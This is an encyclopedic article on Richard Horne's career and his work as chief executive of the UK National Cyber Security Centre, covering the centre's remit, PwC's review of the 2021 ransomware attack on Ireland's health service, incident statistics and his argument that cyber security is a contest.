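# Richard Horne: his career and his work as chief executive of the UK National Cyber Security Centre

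## The National Cyber Security Centre and its chief executive

Richard Horne is the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public body that advises the country on cyber security and helps manage serious attacks. He took up the post in October 2024 after running cyber security at Barclays and then chairing the cyber security practice of PwC UK, an accountancy and consulting firm. The chief executive has a very public role, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the UK's largely secret signals intelligence agency.

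### Origin, functions and limits

George Osborne, then Chancellor, announced plans for a national cyber centre in November 2015. In the Cabinet Office's *New National Cyber Security Centre set to bring UK expertise together* (2016), the minister Matt Hancock confirmed its name and its first head, Ciaran Martin, then Director General Cyber at GCHQ. The centre began work in London on 3 October 2016 and now employs more than 1,000 people.

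The NCSC took over work from four existing bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists them in its guidance on network security law. CESG, the information security arm of GCHQ, advised organisations on protecting their networks. CERT-UK responded to incidents. The Centre for Cyber Assessment, also in GCHQ, wrote threat assessments for government departments. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure handed over only its cyber work, which concerned critical national infrastructure, the systems that essential services such as power, water, health and telecoms depend on.

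After the merger, the NCSC offered small firms, large organisations and government a single point of contact, as it explained in an early statement, *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online*. It also acknowledged that its staff could not respond to every attack, many of which were small and unsophisticated. They would instead give advice and develop protections that worked without each user having to act.

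Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, describes the centre's creation in *Organising a Government for Cyber*, published in 2019 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The institute calls the NCSC the first national cyber centre to join government, intelligence agencies and the private sector in one organisation. At the official opening in February 2017, Philip Hammond, Osborne's successor as Chancellor, announced a scheme to second 100 people from industry to the centre.

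The NCSC is formally the national technical authority on cyber security, which means that the government treats its technical advice on the subject as authoritative. Much of this advice is routine, covering vulnerabilities (flaws in software or equipment that an attacker can use), the patches that fix them, and legacy technology (old systems still in use that are poorly maintained or can no longer be updated). A private consultancy could give much of the same advice.

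The NCSC can draw on GCHQ's intelligence, which a consultancy cannot. In a recruitment advert, Jobs/Redefined's *NCSC Deputy Director for the UK's Private Sector Critical National Infrastructure*, the NCSC says that belonging to GCHQ gives it "unparalleled insight" into current and potential threats. The wording is meant to attract applicants, but an agency that collects foreign communications may learn of a campaign before the victims do, or may be able to connect a break-in at one company to a government or a group working for one. In late 2023, for example, the NCSC publicly attributed a long campaign against British political processes to a group run by the FSB, Russia's security service. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the NCSC's ordinary guidance rests on secret material.

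The NCSC lacks a regulator's power to compel companies. This is clearest in the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which cover operators of essential services and certain digital providers. According to the ICO, the regulations give GCHQ several functions, which the NCSC carries out. Its staff monitor incidents, issue early warnings, respond to incidents that regulators pass on, and deal with their counterparts abroad. Regulators, including the ICO, enforce the regulations. When a digital provider reports an incident to the ICO, the ICO must share the report with the NCSC as soon as reasonably practicable. The NCSC can then offer technical help, while the ICO decides whether the company broke the rules.

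This separation is attractive to a company under attack, since the experts it calls for help cannot fine it. But the separation is not total, because the regulations also require the NCSC to co-operate with regulators when they take enforcement action, and to consult the police where relevant.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give the NCSC more information without making it a regulator. Organisations within the bill's scope would have to notify both their regulator and the NCSC of the most serious incidents within 24 hours, and send a full report within 72 hours. On 19 October 2026, ministers tabled an amendment on learning how AI-related incidents occur and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

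### The chief executive's duties

The chief executive directs the national response to serious incidents. According to the NCSC's recruitment advert, this involves co-ordinating the response to nationally significant attacks, supporting victims as they repair the damage, and leading the work across government. Nationally significant incidents are those the NCSC places in the upper categories of its severity scale. Many of the most serious cases involve ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Once the victim has recovered, there may be a post-incident review of how the attack happened, how the victim responded and what should change.

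The chief executive shares this work with other senior staff, including a director of operations. Paul Chichester held that post from the centre's foundation until December 2026. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* that Chichester was moving to a senior technical role at GCHQ and that Jonathon Ellison, formerly the NCSC's director for national resilience, would succeed him.

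Between incidents, the chief executive is responsible for the centre's advice and threat assessments. Some of the advice is for specialists, such as the Cyber Assessment Framework, which gives operators of critical national infrastructure 14 principles of security and resilience to measure themselves against. Other guidance is for people with no technical training. In March 2024, a month before Horne's appointment, the NCSC published a guide for company chief executives on managing a cyber incident, including how to set up clear decision-making and look after exhausted staff. Threat assessments cover risks further ahead. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

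Computer Weekly's *NCSC announces PwC’s Richard Horne as CEO* summarised the NCSC's description of Horne's role as building up the country's cyber resilience, making security central to the development of technologies such as AI and quantum computing, and managing critical incidents. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in common use, and organisations need years to replace that encryption. The NCSC had already worked with CISA, the US cyber security agency, to persuade governments and technology companies to support guidelines for building AI systems securely from the start.

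Horne's predecessor, Lindy Cameron, had much the same duties. The recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde's 2020 notice, *National Cyber Security Centre announces Lindy Cameron as new CEO*, listed them as overseeing the response to hundreds of incidents a year, improving the resilience of critical infrastructure and identifying the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies. Cameron also had to deal with the coronavirus pandemic.

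The chief executive also speaks for the UK on cyber security. Computer Weekly's *NCSC CEO Lindy Cameron to step down in 2024* described the role as acting as media spokesperson, explaining technical jargon to the public, and working with the highest levels of government and with allied intelligence agencies. The chief executive must also promote cyber skills and diversity in the profession. Each year they launch the NCSC's Annual Review, its main public account of its work and the threats facing the country. The NCSC cannot issue orders, so public speaking is one of its few ways to reach companies that have never asked for its help.

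Horne also sits on GCHQ's board, according to the NCSC's announcement of his appointment, reproduced in 1kadaknews' *NCSC announces Richard Horne as new CEO* (2024). The seat gives the agency's defensive side a say in how GCHQ is run. It also associates the chief executive with decisions about an organisation whose main business is intelligence.

According to the Open Rights Group's *National Cyber Security Centre* page, the NCSC reports to the director of GCHQ. The director is Anne Keast-Butler, who was still in post in December 2026. GCHQ falls under the Foreign Secretary. Horne is therefore neither an independent commissioner nor the head of a separate department, although the public may know his name better than hers.

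The NCSC focuses on the systems of a cyber attack's victim and on the next likely target. Regulators decide whether a company has met its legal duties and can penalise it if it has not, while the police and the National Crime Agency investigate offences and pursue suspects. People outside the field often confuse Horne's job with the work of these other bodies.

Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*, described the force as a partnership between defence and intelligence, set up in 2020 to bring Britain's offensive cyber capabilities under one command. Its members carry out operations against hostile states, terrorists and serious criminals, and in support of the armed forces. GCHQ is a partner in the force, alongside the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. But the force has its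 own commander, and Horne does not run its operations. A new commander, whose name officials had not yet made public, took over in September 2026. Staff do move between offensive and defensive work. Chichester had spent 25 years in both kinds of role before he helped to found the NCSC.

### The 2024 succession

Horne followed two permanent chief executives. Martin led the NCSC from its opening until August 2020, and Lindy Cameron took over that autumn. Cameron had been due to stay until 2025, but the government advertised her job on 13 December 2023. The NCSC then confirmed that she was leaving for a diplomatic post overseas. According to The Record's *Lindy Cameron, head of UK NCSC, to leave cyber agency*, the advertised salary was £147,000 to £189,000, depending on experience, and applications closed on 8 January 2024. Candidates did not have to be civil servants, so people from private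 companies could apply.

Cameron left in early 2024 to become High Commissioner to India, and has been the most senior official at the Foreign Office since October 2026. Felicity Oswald, the NCSC's chief operating officer, became interim chief executive. According to the profile *Felicity Oswald* from CSaP, a Cambridge science and policy centre, she had led the design and building of the NCSC up to the formal opening of its headquarters.

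On 19 April 2024 the NCSC named Horne as its next chief executive and Cameron's permanent successor. He took over in October from Oswald, who had run the organisation through the summer. At his first Annual Review launch that December, Horne thanked her for leading the centre through much of a busy year (Horne, 2024, *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*). She was due to return to her post as chief operating officer.

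Keast-Butler gave her reasons in a statement quoted in *National Cyber Security Centre names Richard Horne as new chief executive* (Landi, 2024). She pointed to Horne's experience of helping major companies and organisations to understand and manage their cyber security and respond to incidents. She also expected him to keep driving the subject "up the boardroom agenda" and to develop the NCSC's partnerships. Both reasons suit an organisation that has to persuade. If the NCSC cannot order a board to spend money on security, it helps to have a chief executive who has spent years advising boards. However, the statement was written to welcome a new appointee and did not compare him with the other candidates.

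Horne's background still differed from those of Martin and Cameron. The Record's *UK cyber agency NCSC announces Richard Horne as its next chief executive* described him as the first head of the NCSC with any formal academic training in cyber security, based on his doctorate in mathematics. Martin and Cameron had both studied history at Oxford and made their careers in the civil service. Martin came to the job from within GCHQ. Cameron had worked in international development and at the Northern Ireland Office, with postings in Iraq and Afghanistan, and told Computer Weekly in 2022 that the common thread in her career was "crisis leadership".

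The contrast in degrees can mislead, because Martin had been in charge of cyber security at GCHQ before the NCSC existed. The larger difference was that Horne's two predecessors knew government from the inside and had to learn how companies deal with cyber risk, whereas he had spent most of his career in the kind of organisation that the NCSC is trying to influence. He did have some experience of government, having spent part of 2011 on secondment to the Cabinet Office. The NCSC had also recruited from industry in September 2023, when it named Ollie Whitehouse, previously of the security company NCC Group, as its chief technology officer.

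## Horne's career before government: Barclays, the Cabinet Office and PwC

### Mathematics and cryptography

Horne trained as a mathematician and completed his doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 1996. His thesis was titled *On Point-Weighted Designs*, according to The Record. A design arranges points into sets, called blocks, that overlap in a regular pattern. In a point-weighted design, each point has a whole-number weight, and the weights in every block add up to the same total. For example, with two points of weight 2 and four of weight 1, one block could contain the two heavier points and another the four lighter ones, since both add up to 4.

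The idea came from cryptography. Dent (2001), whose Royal Holloway thesis *On the theory of Point Weight Designs* built on Horne's, explains that every ordinary design corresponds to a scheme for sharing secrets among a group. Each person knows the same number of secrets, and the same number of people know each secret, so everybody is equally important, which the group may not want. In the mid-1990s, researchers at Royal Holloway proposed adding weights to avoid this. Horne and another doctoral student, Tracey Powlesland, each wrote a rule for how the blocks should overlap. Horne's rule required every set of a given number of points to appear together in the same number of blocks, while Powlesland's applied to sets of a given total weight.

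Horne's thesis was in pure mathematics, motivated by cryptography, and had little to do with defending a company's network. The Record's description of his studies as formal academic training in cyber security is therefore slightly overstated.

In a 2026 episode of the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat* (Season 2, Episode 7), Horne said that a passion for pure maths had led him to cryptography and then to what became cyber security. He recalled that when RSA, a widely used encryption method, was first put into practice, engineers chose short exponents to make the arithmetic easier and then realised that this introduced weaknesses. With an exponent of 3, for instance, the sender cubes the message and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large public number. If the message is short, its cube may be smaller than that number, so the remainder is the cube itself and anyone can recover the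 message by taking the cube root.

Horne's early work also included chip and PIN payment cards, another practical use of cryptography. The chip holds a secret key and produces a new code for each purchase, so a thief cannot reuse a code copied from an earlier purchase.

### Barclays

Horne worked at Barclays for about 12 years, until 2013. According to The Org's *Richard Horne*, a biography from his later years at PwC, his first main post there was chief operating officer for the global IT operations of the retail and commercial bank. The job was to keep systems running, which can conflict with security because installing a patch may mean taking an important system offline for a time.

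He then built and led the teams, and developed the tools, that protected the retail and commercial bank's systems and electronic data around the world. In an interview from about 2015 with CISI, a professional body for the securities and investment industry, Horne said that large-scale attacks on banks' customers began in 2007. Most firms had been concentrating on their own systems, but a criminal could infect a customer's computer with a Trojan, a malicious program that looks harmless, and interfere with payments from there. The bank could lose money this way even if its own network was well protected.

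After his secondment to the Cabinet Office in 2011, Horne became managing director of cyber security at Barclays. He answered to the board for managing cyber risk across the group, so he had to explain technical weaknesses to directors and persuade other parts of the bank to fix them. He told the FBI podcast that a company's head of information security has a lonely job, seeing problems across the organisation that only its wider leadership can solve.

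There is little evidence of how well Horne did at Barclays. PwC's profile of him says that people largely credited him as the driving force behind significant security improvements at his previous employer, which it identifies only as a FTSE 100 financial institution. The profile does not measure those improvements, and PwC was advertising a partner whose time it sold to clients. His promotion to a post answerable to the board is better evidence that Barclays thought well of him, but it does not show how much safer the bank became.

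In *Cyber Security in Practice*, a talk he gave at Oxford while at Barclays, Horne acknowledged that people often used "cyber security" as a new label for existing topics. But he thought large organisations faced a new kind of risk, and that traditional risk management had to change to deal with it. The traditional method is to list the risks, score each one for likelihood and impact, and review the scores every few months. This works reasonably well for fire or flood, but less well against an opponent who can change tactics between reviews or get in through somebody else's computer.

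### The Cabinet Office and the 2011 strategy

Horne spent 2011 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, the department that co-ordinates policy across government. His task was to help shape a national cyber security plan covering the wider economy as well as the government's own systems.

The government published its Cyber Security Strategy that November. It had four aims: to tackle cyber crime and make the UK one of the safest places in the world to do business online; to make the country more resilient to attacks; to help shape an open and stable cyberspace; and to build the necessary knowledge and skills. Ministers had announced the programme's four-year budget of £650 million in October 2010, before Horne's secondment began.

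The Org, The Record and Computer Weekly all credit Horne with helping to develop the strategy, but none separates his contribution from that of the officials he worked with. His secondment shows that the government wanted a banker's view early on, when much of the infrastructure it hoped to protect belonged to private companies.

Horne also represented the UK on security matters at the OECD, the European Commission and the international standards body ISO, according to Nok Nok Labs' *Dr. Richard Horne*. He advised several young security companies, including Ionic Security, Noetic, Cado and Nok Nok Labs, which makes technology for logging in without passwords. He had also sat on the advisory board of PGP Corporation, an encryption company, before Symantec bought it.

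### Advising companies at PwC

Horne joined PwC as a partner in October 2013 and rose to chair its UK cyber security practice. He developed the firm's cyber security services and sold them to companies in every industry. He had been responsible for defending one organisation at Barclays, but at PwC he advised clients, who decided whether to follow his advice.

A month after he joined, Horne told a conference in Dublin that no company could prevent every breach. Kennedy (2013) reported in *Understand the value of the data you hold* that Horne advised firms to work out what they held that an attacker might want, monitor their systems closely enough to notice a break-in, and then contain it. He also advised them to consider security early in strategic decisions. He said hackers often left banks alone because other targets were easier. In one attempted attack, criminals sent emails that looked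 like ordinary business correspondence, but they failed because several of the people on the emails knew each other and noticed something odd.

PwC also tested its clients' defences by simulating attacks on them, and Horne told CISI that regulators were adopting the technique. The Bank of England's Waking Shark II exercise tested how the wholesale banking sector would respond to a sustained attack. CBEST, a framework the Bank launched in 2014, tested firms individually, with testers attempting what a real hacker would have to do. Horne also wanted firms to consider the security of their suppliers. He cited the breach at the US retailer Target, which cost the company more than $162 million. The attackers stole network credentials from Target's heating and air conditioning supplier, then took millions of customers' card details.

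PwC and the defence company BAE Systems, working alongside the NCSC, investigated a much larger attack through suppliers. The two companies published their findings in April 2017 as *Operation Cloud Hopper*. A hacking group in China, which security researchers call APT10, had broken into managed service providers, the firms that run other companies' IT. These providers need access to their customers' networks, so once the attackers had stolen a provider's credentials, they could enter those networks, collect data and send it back out through the provider. A single break-in could therefore give them access to many companies, and a customer's security staff could mistake the intruder for the supplier doing routine work.

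In December 2018 the British and American governments publicly linked APT10 to China's Ministry of State Security. This supported the investigators' view of where the attacks came from. Cloud Hopper was an early example of the NCSC, then only months old, working with private investigators who had seen parts of a campaign from inside their clients' networks. Teams at all three organisations share the credit, and it is hard to say how much of it is Horne's.

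### The review of the Irish health service attack

PwC's best-documented work from Horne's time there concerns Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. In May 2021 criminals attacked the HSE with the Conti ransomware, in what appears to have been the first ransomware attack to affect an entire national health service. The HSE had about 4,000 locations, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices.

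The HSE's board commissioned a post-incident review that June. After an initial scoping phase, PwC's team spent 14 weeks studying documents and interviewing staff, and the firm delivered its report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), on 3 December. Horne oversaw the review, according to his official biography, but the report is signed in the firm's name and was the work of a large international team, so its individual judgements may not be his.

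#### How the attack unfolded

On 16 March 2021 the attackers sent an HSE employee a phishing email with an Excel file attached. The employee opened the file on 18 March, and it infected the workstation with malware. The antivirus software on that machine had not been updated for more than a year.

The attackers had access to HSE systems for the next eight weeks. They took over accounts with administrator privileges, which let them move between systems and copy data. According to PwC's timeline, they did not compromise the HSE's own servers until 7 May. They broke into seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May. Much of the spread therefore happened in the last week, when the HSE could still have limited the damage.

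There were several warnings that week, but none led the HSE to open a cyber security investigation. On 10 May one hospital found malicious activity on a domain controller, a server that manages access to a network. On 12 May another hospital alerted the office of the HSE's chief information officer. The next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. That same day the hospital that had raised the alert, along with the Department of Health, stopped the attackers on its own network. This is strong evidence that the HSE could have done more with the information it had.

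The attackers set off the ransomware at about 1am on Friday 14 May. Hospitals began to report encrypted systems at 2.50am, and the HSE responded by switching off all its IT and disconnecting the national health network from the internet. This shut the attackers out, but healthcare staff also lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and went back to pen and paper. Managers estimated that the attackers had encrypted 80% of the HSE's IT environment. The Stack reported that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres.

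The HSE and the Irish government announced the same day that they would not pay a ransom. The Defence Forces and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the British one, helped organise the response. But the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so the teams could not begin with the most important ones.

On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a decryption key. The HSE's incident response contractor confirmed the next day that the key worked. Staff still had to decrypt the servers, clean the workstations and restore the applications. By 14 June they had decrypted about 47% of the servers and restored about 51% of the applications. By 21 September they had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would very probably have taken much longer, and the HSE would have lost a lot of data, because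 it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General compared these times with averages for other attacks in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70. The first figure makes the HSE's detection look better than it was, because the 57 days ended only when the attackers encrypted its systems. The long recovery time is a better measure of its performance, though few organisations have to restore an entire national health service at once.

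#### What PwC found

PwC described the attackers' methods as simple and well known. The attack succeeded because the HSE's defences were weak, and PwC attributed much of that weakness to how the organisation was run. No single senior person was responsible for cyber security. The HSE had had only an interim chief information officer since the end of 2018, and the role carried little authority over the many organisations on the network. The HSE had about 15 full-time-equivalent staff in security, two of them students, and PwC judged that they lacked the expertise their work required.

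The network's design made this worse. Hospitals had varying freedom to run their own IT, but they shared a network with few internal barriers and no minimum security standard for joining, so a weakness in one hospital could endanger all the others.

The HSE had rated cyber security as a high risk in its risk register since early 2019, and at the time of the attack it put the likelihood of a major impact at 75%. A board committee discussed the risk with managers in September 2020, and they drew up a new plan to reduce it. Some of the actions were not due until after the attack, and those that managers had completed made no material difference. PwC concluded that nobody had fully explained to the board how serious the exposure was. The case fits Horne's argument at Oxford well, because the HSE had identified the risk, scored it and reviewed it every quarter, and was still very easy to attack.

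The HSE's emergency plans had a similar gap. They covered bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, all of which bring a surge of patients, but they assumed that the HSE's systems would keep working. It had no plan for losing all of its IT. Services that still relied on paper records probably coped best. Experience from the pandemic helped managers run the response, and PwC praised the effort of staff throughout the health service.

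The HSE was also lucky that the attackers did not target medical devices, destroy data on a large scale, or encrypt cloud systems such as the one for Covid-19 vaccinations. PwC warned that a similar attack could still succeed, and that the next one might do more harm.

PwC recommended four main changes:

- stronger oversight of IT and cyber security, including a board committee
- a permanent chief technology and transformation officer
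- a chief information security officer with a properly staffed team
- a programme to keep clinical services going when IT fails.

It also advised other organisations, among other things, to test their defences with simulated attacks and sign contracts in advance with incident response specialists. PwC sold such services, so it stood to gain from this advice. Its account of the attack is more persuasive because much of it rests on dated events and the HSE's own records. But the team looked at only a sample of hospitals and did not independently verify everything the HSE told it.

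The US Department of Health and Human Services used the review as the basis for a briefing on the lessons of the attack, which it called the largest known attack on a health service's computer systems. The briefing shows that another health authority found the review useful, but not whether the HSE carried out its recommendations.

PwC expected this work to cost several times the HSE's existing spending on technology and resilience, over a number of years. In 2021 the HSE had a budget of nearly €22 billion and allotted less than 1% of it to IT, with €82 million for running costs and €120 million for capital spending. PwC blamed the frailty of the HSE's systems on many years of too little investment. Horne was still making that complaint about critical systems in November 2026, as Harding (2026) reported in *UK cyber chief warns 'upgrade your tech defences' after supermarket hacks*.

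## Horne's work as chief executive since October 2024

### Managing incidents

The NCSC and law enforcement sort cyber attacks into six categories by the harm they do or could do. Category 1 is a national cyber emergency, with sustained disruption to essential services or a threat to national security. Category 2 is a highly significant incident, which could seriously affect essential services or the economy. Category 3 is a significant incident, such as a damaging attack on a large organisation. The NCSC counts all three as nationally significant. According to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*, law enforcement leads the response to Category 5, an attack on a small organisation that could affect a larger one, and local police handle Category 6, which includes attacks on individuals.

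An attack's category does not depend on the attacker's skill. The criminals who attacked the Irish health service used simple methods, but a similar attack on the NHS would rank near the top of the scale.

The NCSC's Annual Reviews give these figures:

| Year to 31 August | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
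| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The figures in the 2024 Review cover a period before Horne arrived, though he launched it two months into the job. In his first year, the total number of incidents barely changed, but nationally significant incidents more than doubled. None reached Category 1, and highly significant incidents rose by 50%, from 12 to 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, a news report on the 2025 Review. Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) mistakenly gives 50% as the rise in nationally significant incidents, which was about 130%.

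The rise from 12 to 18 is weak evidence of a trend. If such attacks happened at random, at a steady average of 15 a year, the counts for two successive years would differ by six or more about 30% of the time. Chance cannot plausibly explain the rise from 89 to 204, but it could have been caused by more attacks, more reporting by victims or a change in how staff classified incidents.

The 204 nationally significant incidents over 52 weeks averaged about four a week, the figure that headlines used. Horne said the NCSC was still handling about four a week on average in his keynote on 22 April 2026 at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference (Tabahriti, 2026, *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*).

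This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 Review, which recorded 80 in the year to August, or about 1.5 a week. At four a week, the NCSC would have passed 130 by the day of the speech. Horne may have been averaging over a longer period, or the NCSC may have changed its classification. The fall from 204 to 80 is therefore poor evidence that the country became safer. Reports to the NCSC rose slightly over the same period, from 1,727 to 1,831, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

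Horne gave a separate count for critical national infrastructure in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) on 17 June 2026. The NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed that about 75% of them, or about 150, had links to state actors. The count covers the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) dates it from June 2025. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), wrongly gives the period as five months and attributes all 200 attacks to states. Two hundred in five months would mean 480 a year, more than all the incidents the NCSC handled in any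 year in the table.

These counts depend on how many attacks hostile groups launch, how many victims ask for help, and how many break-ins the NCSC finds that the victims had missed, so they don't measure how well the NCSC does its job. The count would go up if Horne's staff became better at detection, and would probably go down if they persuaded more companies to install patches. It would be more useful to know how long attackers went unnoticed and how quickly victims recovered, the measures Ireland's state auditor used to judge the health service.

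The NCSC's warnings to victims are a better measure of its own work. In the year before Horne arrived, it sent 542 tailored notifications to organisations affected by an incident, up from 258 a year earlier, according to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024). Almost half concerned malware that attackers install before they deploy ransomware, so the victim still had a chance to remove it. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise. But warnings are only useful if somebody acts on them, which the Irish health service had failed to do.

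Horne told the RUSI audience that his teams were regularly finding and stopping breaches before the attackers' intent became clear, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). This may be their most valuable work, but he gave no details, and outsiders cannot check his claim.

### Getting advice followed

In his first major speech, on 3 December 2024, Horne said he had been struck most since taking the job by the "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's defences. He said organisations needed to make much wider use of the advice and frameworks the NCSC had published since it opened. He cited the attacks on the British Library and on Synnovis, a supplier to the NHS, as examples of the damage. He also wanted organisations to stop treating security as a "necessary evil" and see it as an investment in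 their business.

Horne was making a judgement when he said the gap between threat and defences was widening. He drew partly on GCHQ intelligence that the public cannot see, and there is no common unit for measuring threat and defences. But his complaint about neglected advice fits what the NCSC finds after attacks. In the 2026 Review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. Even state-linked hackers often used vulnerabilities that already had a patch, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

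Much of the NCSC's basic advice is in Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that began in 2014. It asks organisations to use firewalls, configure their systems securely, install updates promptly, limit what each user account can do and protect against malware. In the same speech, Horne cited research from insurers showing that organisations with these controls were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance.

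That comparison does not prove that the controls caused the difference. An organisation that adopts them probably takes security more seriously. It may also have newer equipment and better IT staff, and might have made few claims even without the controls. Size could matter too, since a large company has more computers to attack. Claims also leave out uninsured victims and losses too small to claim for.

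A better test would follow organisations of similar size in the same industry, before and after some of them adopted the controls. Better still, the government could offer free help with Cyber Essentials to a random selection of firms and compare their later claims with those of other firms. The controls very probably prevent attacks, because they block methods that attackers commonly use, but the 92% figure is likely to overstate how many.

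Customers are also limited in what they can do about products that were insecure when they bought them. In his 2024 speech, Horne called for a market that rewards manufacturers for building in security from the start. Ollie Whitehouse, his chief technology officer, wrote the following year that the industry knew how to make secure products but lacked the commercial incentive, according to Martin. The government has since announced plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Such liability would put pressure on suppliers in a way that the NCSC cannot, because it has no regulatory power.

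The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put similar pressure on operators of essential services by requiring them to improve their defences. Horne said in 2024 that it would extend the current regulations to more services and supply chains, strengthen regulators and require more reporting of incidents. As introduced, the bill covers managed service providers, the kind of company that APT10 used to reach its victims in Operation Cloud Hopper. Ministers were still amending it in October 2026, almost a year after its introduction, so it cannot have affected the incident figures above.

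Many companies will still be free to ignore the NCSC. The existing regulations do not cover car makers or supermarkets, for example, although both have suffered serious attacks. The government has tried to persuade such firms instead. At CYBERUK the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits large organisations to treating cyber security as a board responsibility, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). He also announced £90 million over three years, some of it to support small and medium-sized firms.

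Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at RUSI, questioned whether the UK's strategy was having an effect quickly enough as the threat grew (*Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, 2025). He thought the NCSC was doing what it could within a limited mandate by issuing guidance, promoting Cyber Essentials and paying for research into which measures work. His criticism was therefore aimed more at the government than at Horne.

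Jarnecki's evidence was the 50% rise in highly significant incidents and the 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover. The rise was only six incidents and may have been chance. The three attacks are better evidence, because these large companies had the money to protect themselves and were still breached after nearly nine years of NCSC guidance.

After Horne's keynote, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* quoted Anthony Young, chief executive of the security company Bridewell, as saying that most businesses were not well prepared for a sustained attack by a state and were still struggling with basic controls. Young blamed shrinking security budgets and executives who only paid lip service to security. Bridewell sells security services, so he has an interest in larger budgets, but his account of businesses struggling with basic controls matches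 the NCSC's.

### Persuading boards and the public

In October 2025 Horne complained that organisations had left cyber security to their technical staff for too long, and told business leaders to take responsibility for it themselves. DIGIT reported that ministers wrote to the chief executives and chairs of leading companies with the same message. Incident counts are a poor measure of the NCSC's performance, but they help convey this message because a rate like "four a week" is easy to remember. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) described the figures behind that rate as a wake-up call.

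Horne has also tried to change how boards think about cyber security by describing it as a "contest" instead of a "risk". He spoke of a "contest for cyberspace" in December 2024, and Kauffman's *UK cyber chief urges persistence, partnership in digital defense* reports that he used the word again the following year, on his first official trip to the United States. He set out the full argument in his RUSI lecture. It has something in common with a talk he gave at Oxford while at Barclays, in which he said that traditional risk management had to change.

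In the traditional approach, a company scores a risk, decides how much loss it can tolerate, and spends enough to bring the risk down to that level. Managers may also compare their defences with those of rival firms. The NCSC has long taught this approach. As The Record pointed out, the first objective of the agency's Cyber Assessment Framework is "managing security risk", and its other guidance explains how to decide how much risk to accept.

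Horne argued that attackers keep improving, so no level of defence stays adequate for long. He said the answer to executives who ask when they will be done investing in cyber security is "never". He also thought comparisons with rivals were misleading, since every firm in an industry could have similar defences that were all too weak. In his view, the only benchmark that mattered was how a company's capability and performance compared with its attackers'.

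This argument is stronger when the attackers are criminals than when they are states. Criminals who want money can move on to an easier target, as Horne had said of banks in 2013, so it helps to be better defended than one's rivals. A state that wants access to a particular power or telecoms network is less likely to give up. In the lecture Horne warned that states were gaining footholds in British infrastructure so that they could cause mass disruption in a future conflict. His clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure by hackers linked to the Chinese state.

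A board would also find it difficult to follow Horne's advice exactly. A company can find out roughly what its competitors do, but a hostile state keeps its capabilities secret. Simulated attacks, which PwC sold when Horne worked there, can help by copying the methods of known groups. Boards must also decide how much to spend, and "never" only covers how long to keep spending. With a limited budget, they still have to choose which systems to protect first, which requires some estimate of likelihood and harm. In practice, the contest adds a more demanding test to risk management rather than replacing it.

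Horne's wording also follows a wider change among Western governments. In 2022, for example, NATO described cyberspace as "contested at all times". The language suits a military alliance, but a retailer could reasonably be unsure whether its opponent is China or a gang that wants a ransom.

The evidence suggests that criminal gangs did more damage to the UK than hostile states in 2025. In RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), a commentator from the institute said that the Russian state had not directed the year's most disruptive attacks, on M&S, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, and that crime was having a bigger impact on the UK than any hostile state. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from the attack on it, which the NCSC said contributed to the UK economy growing by only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025.

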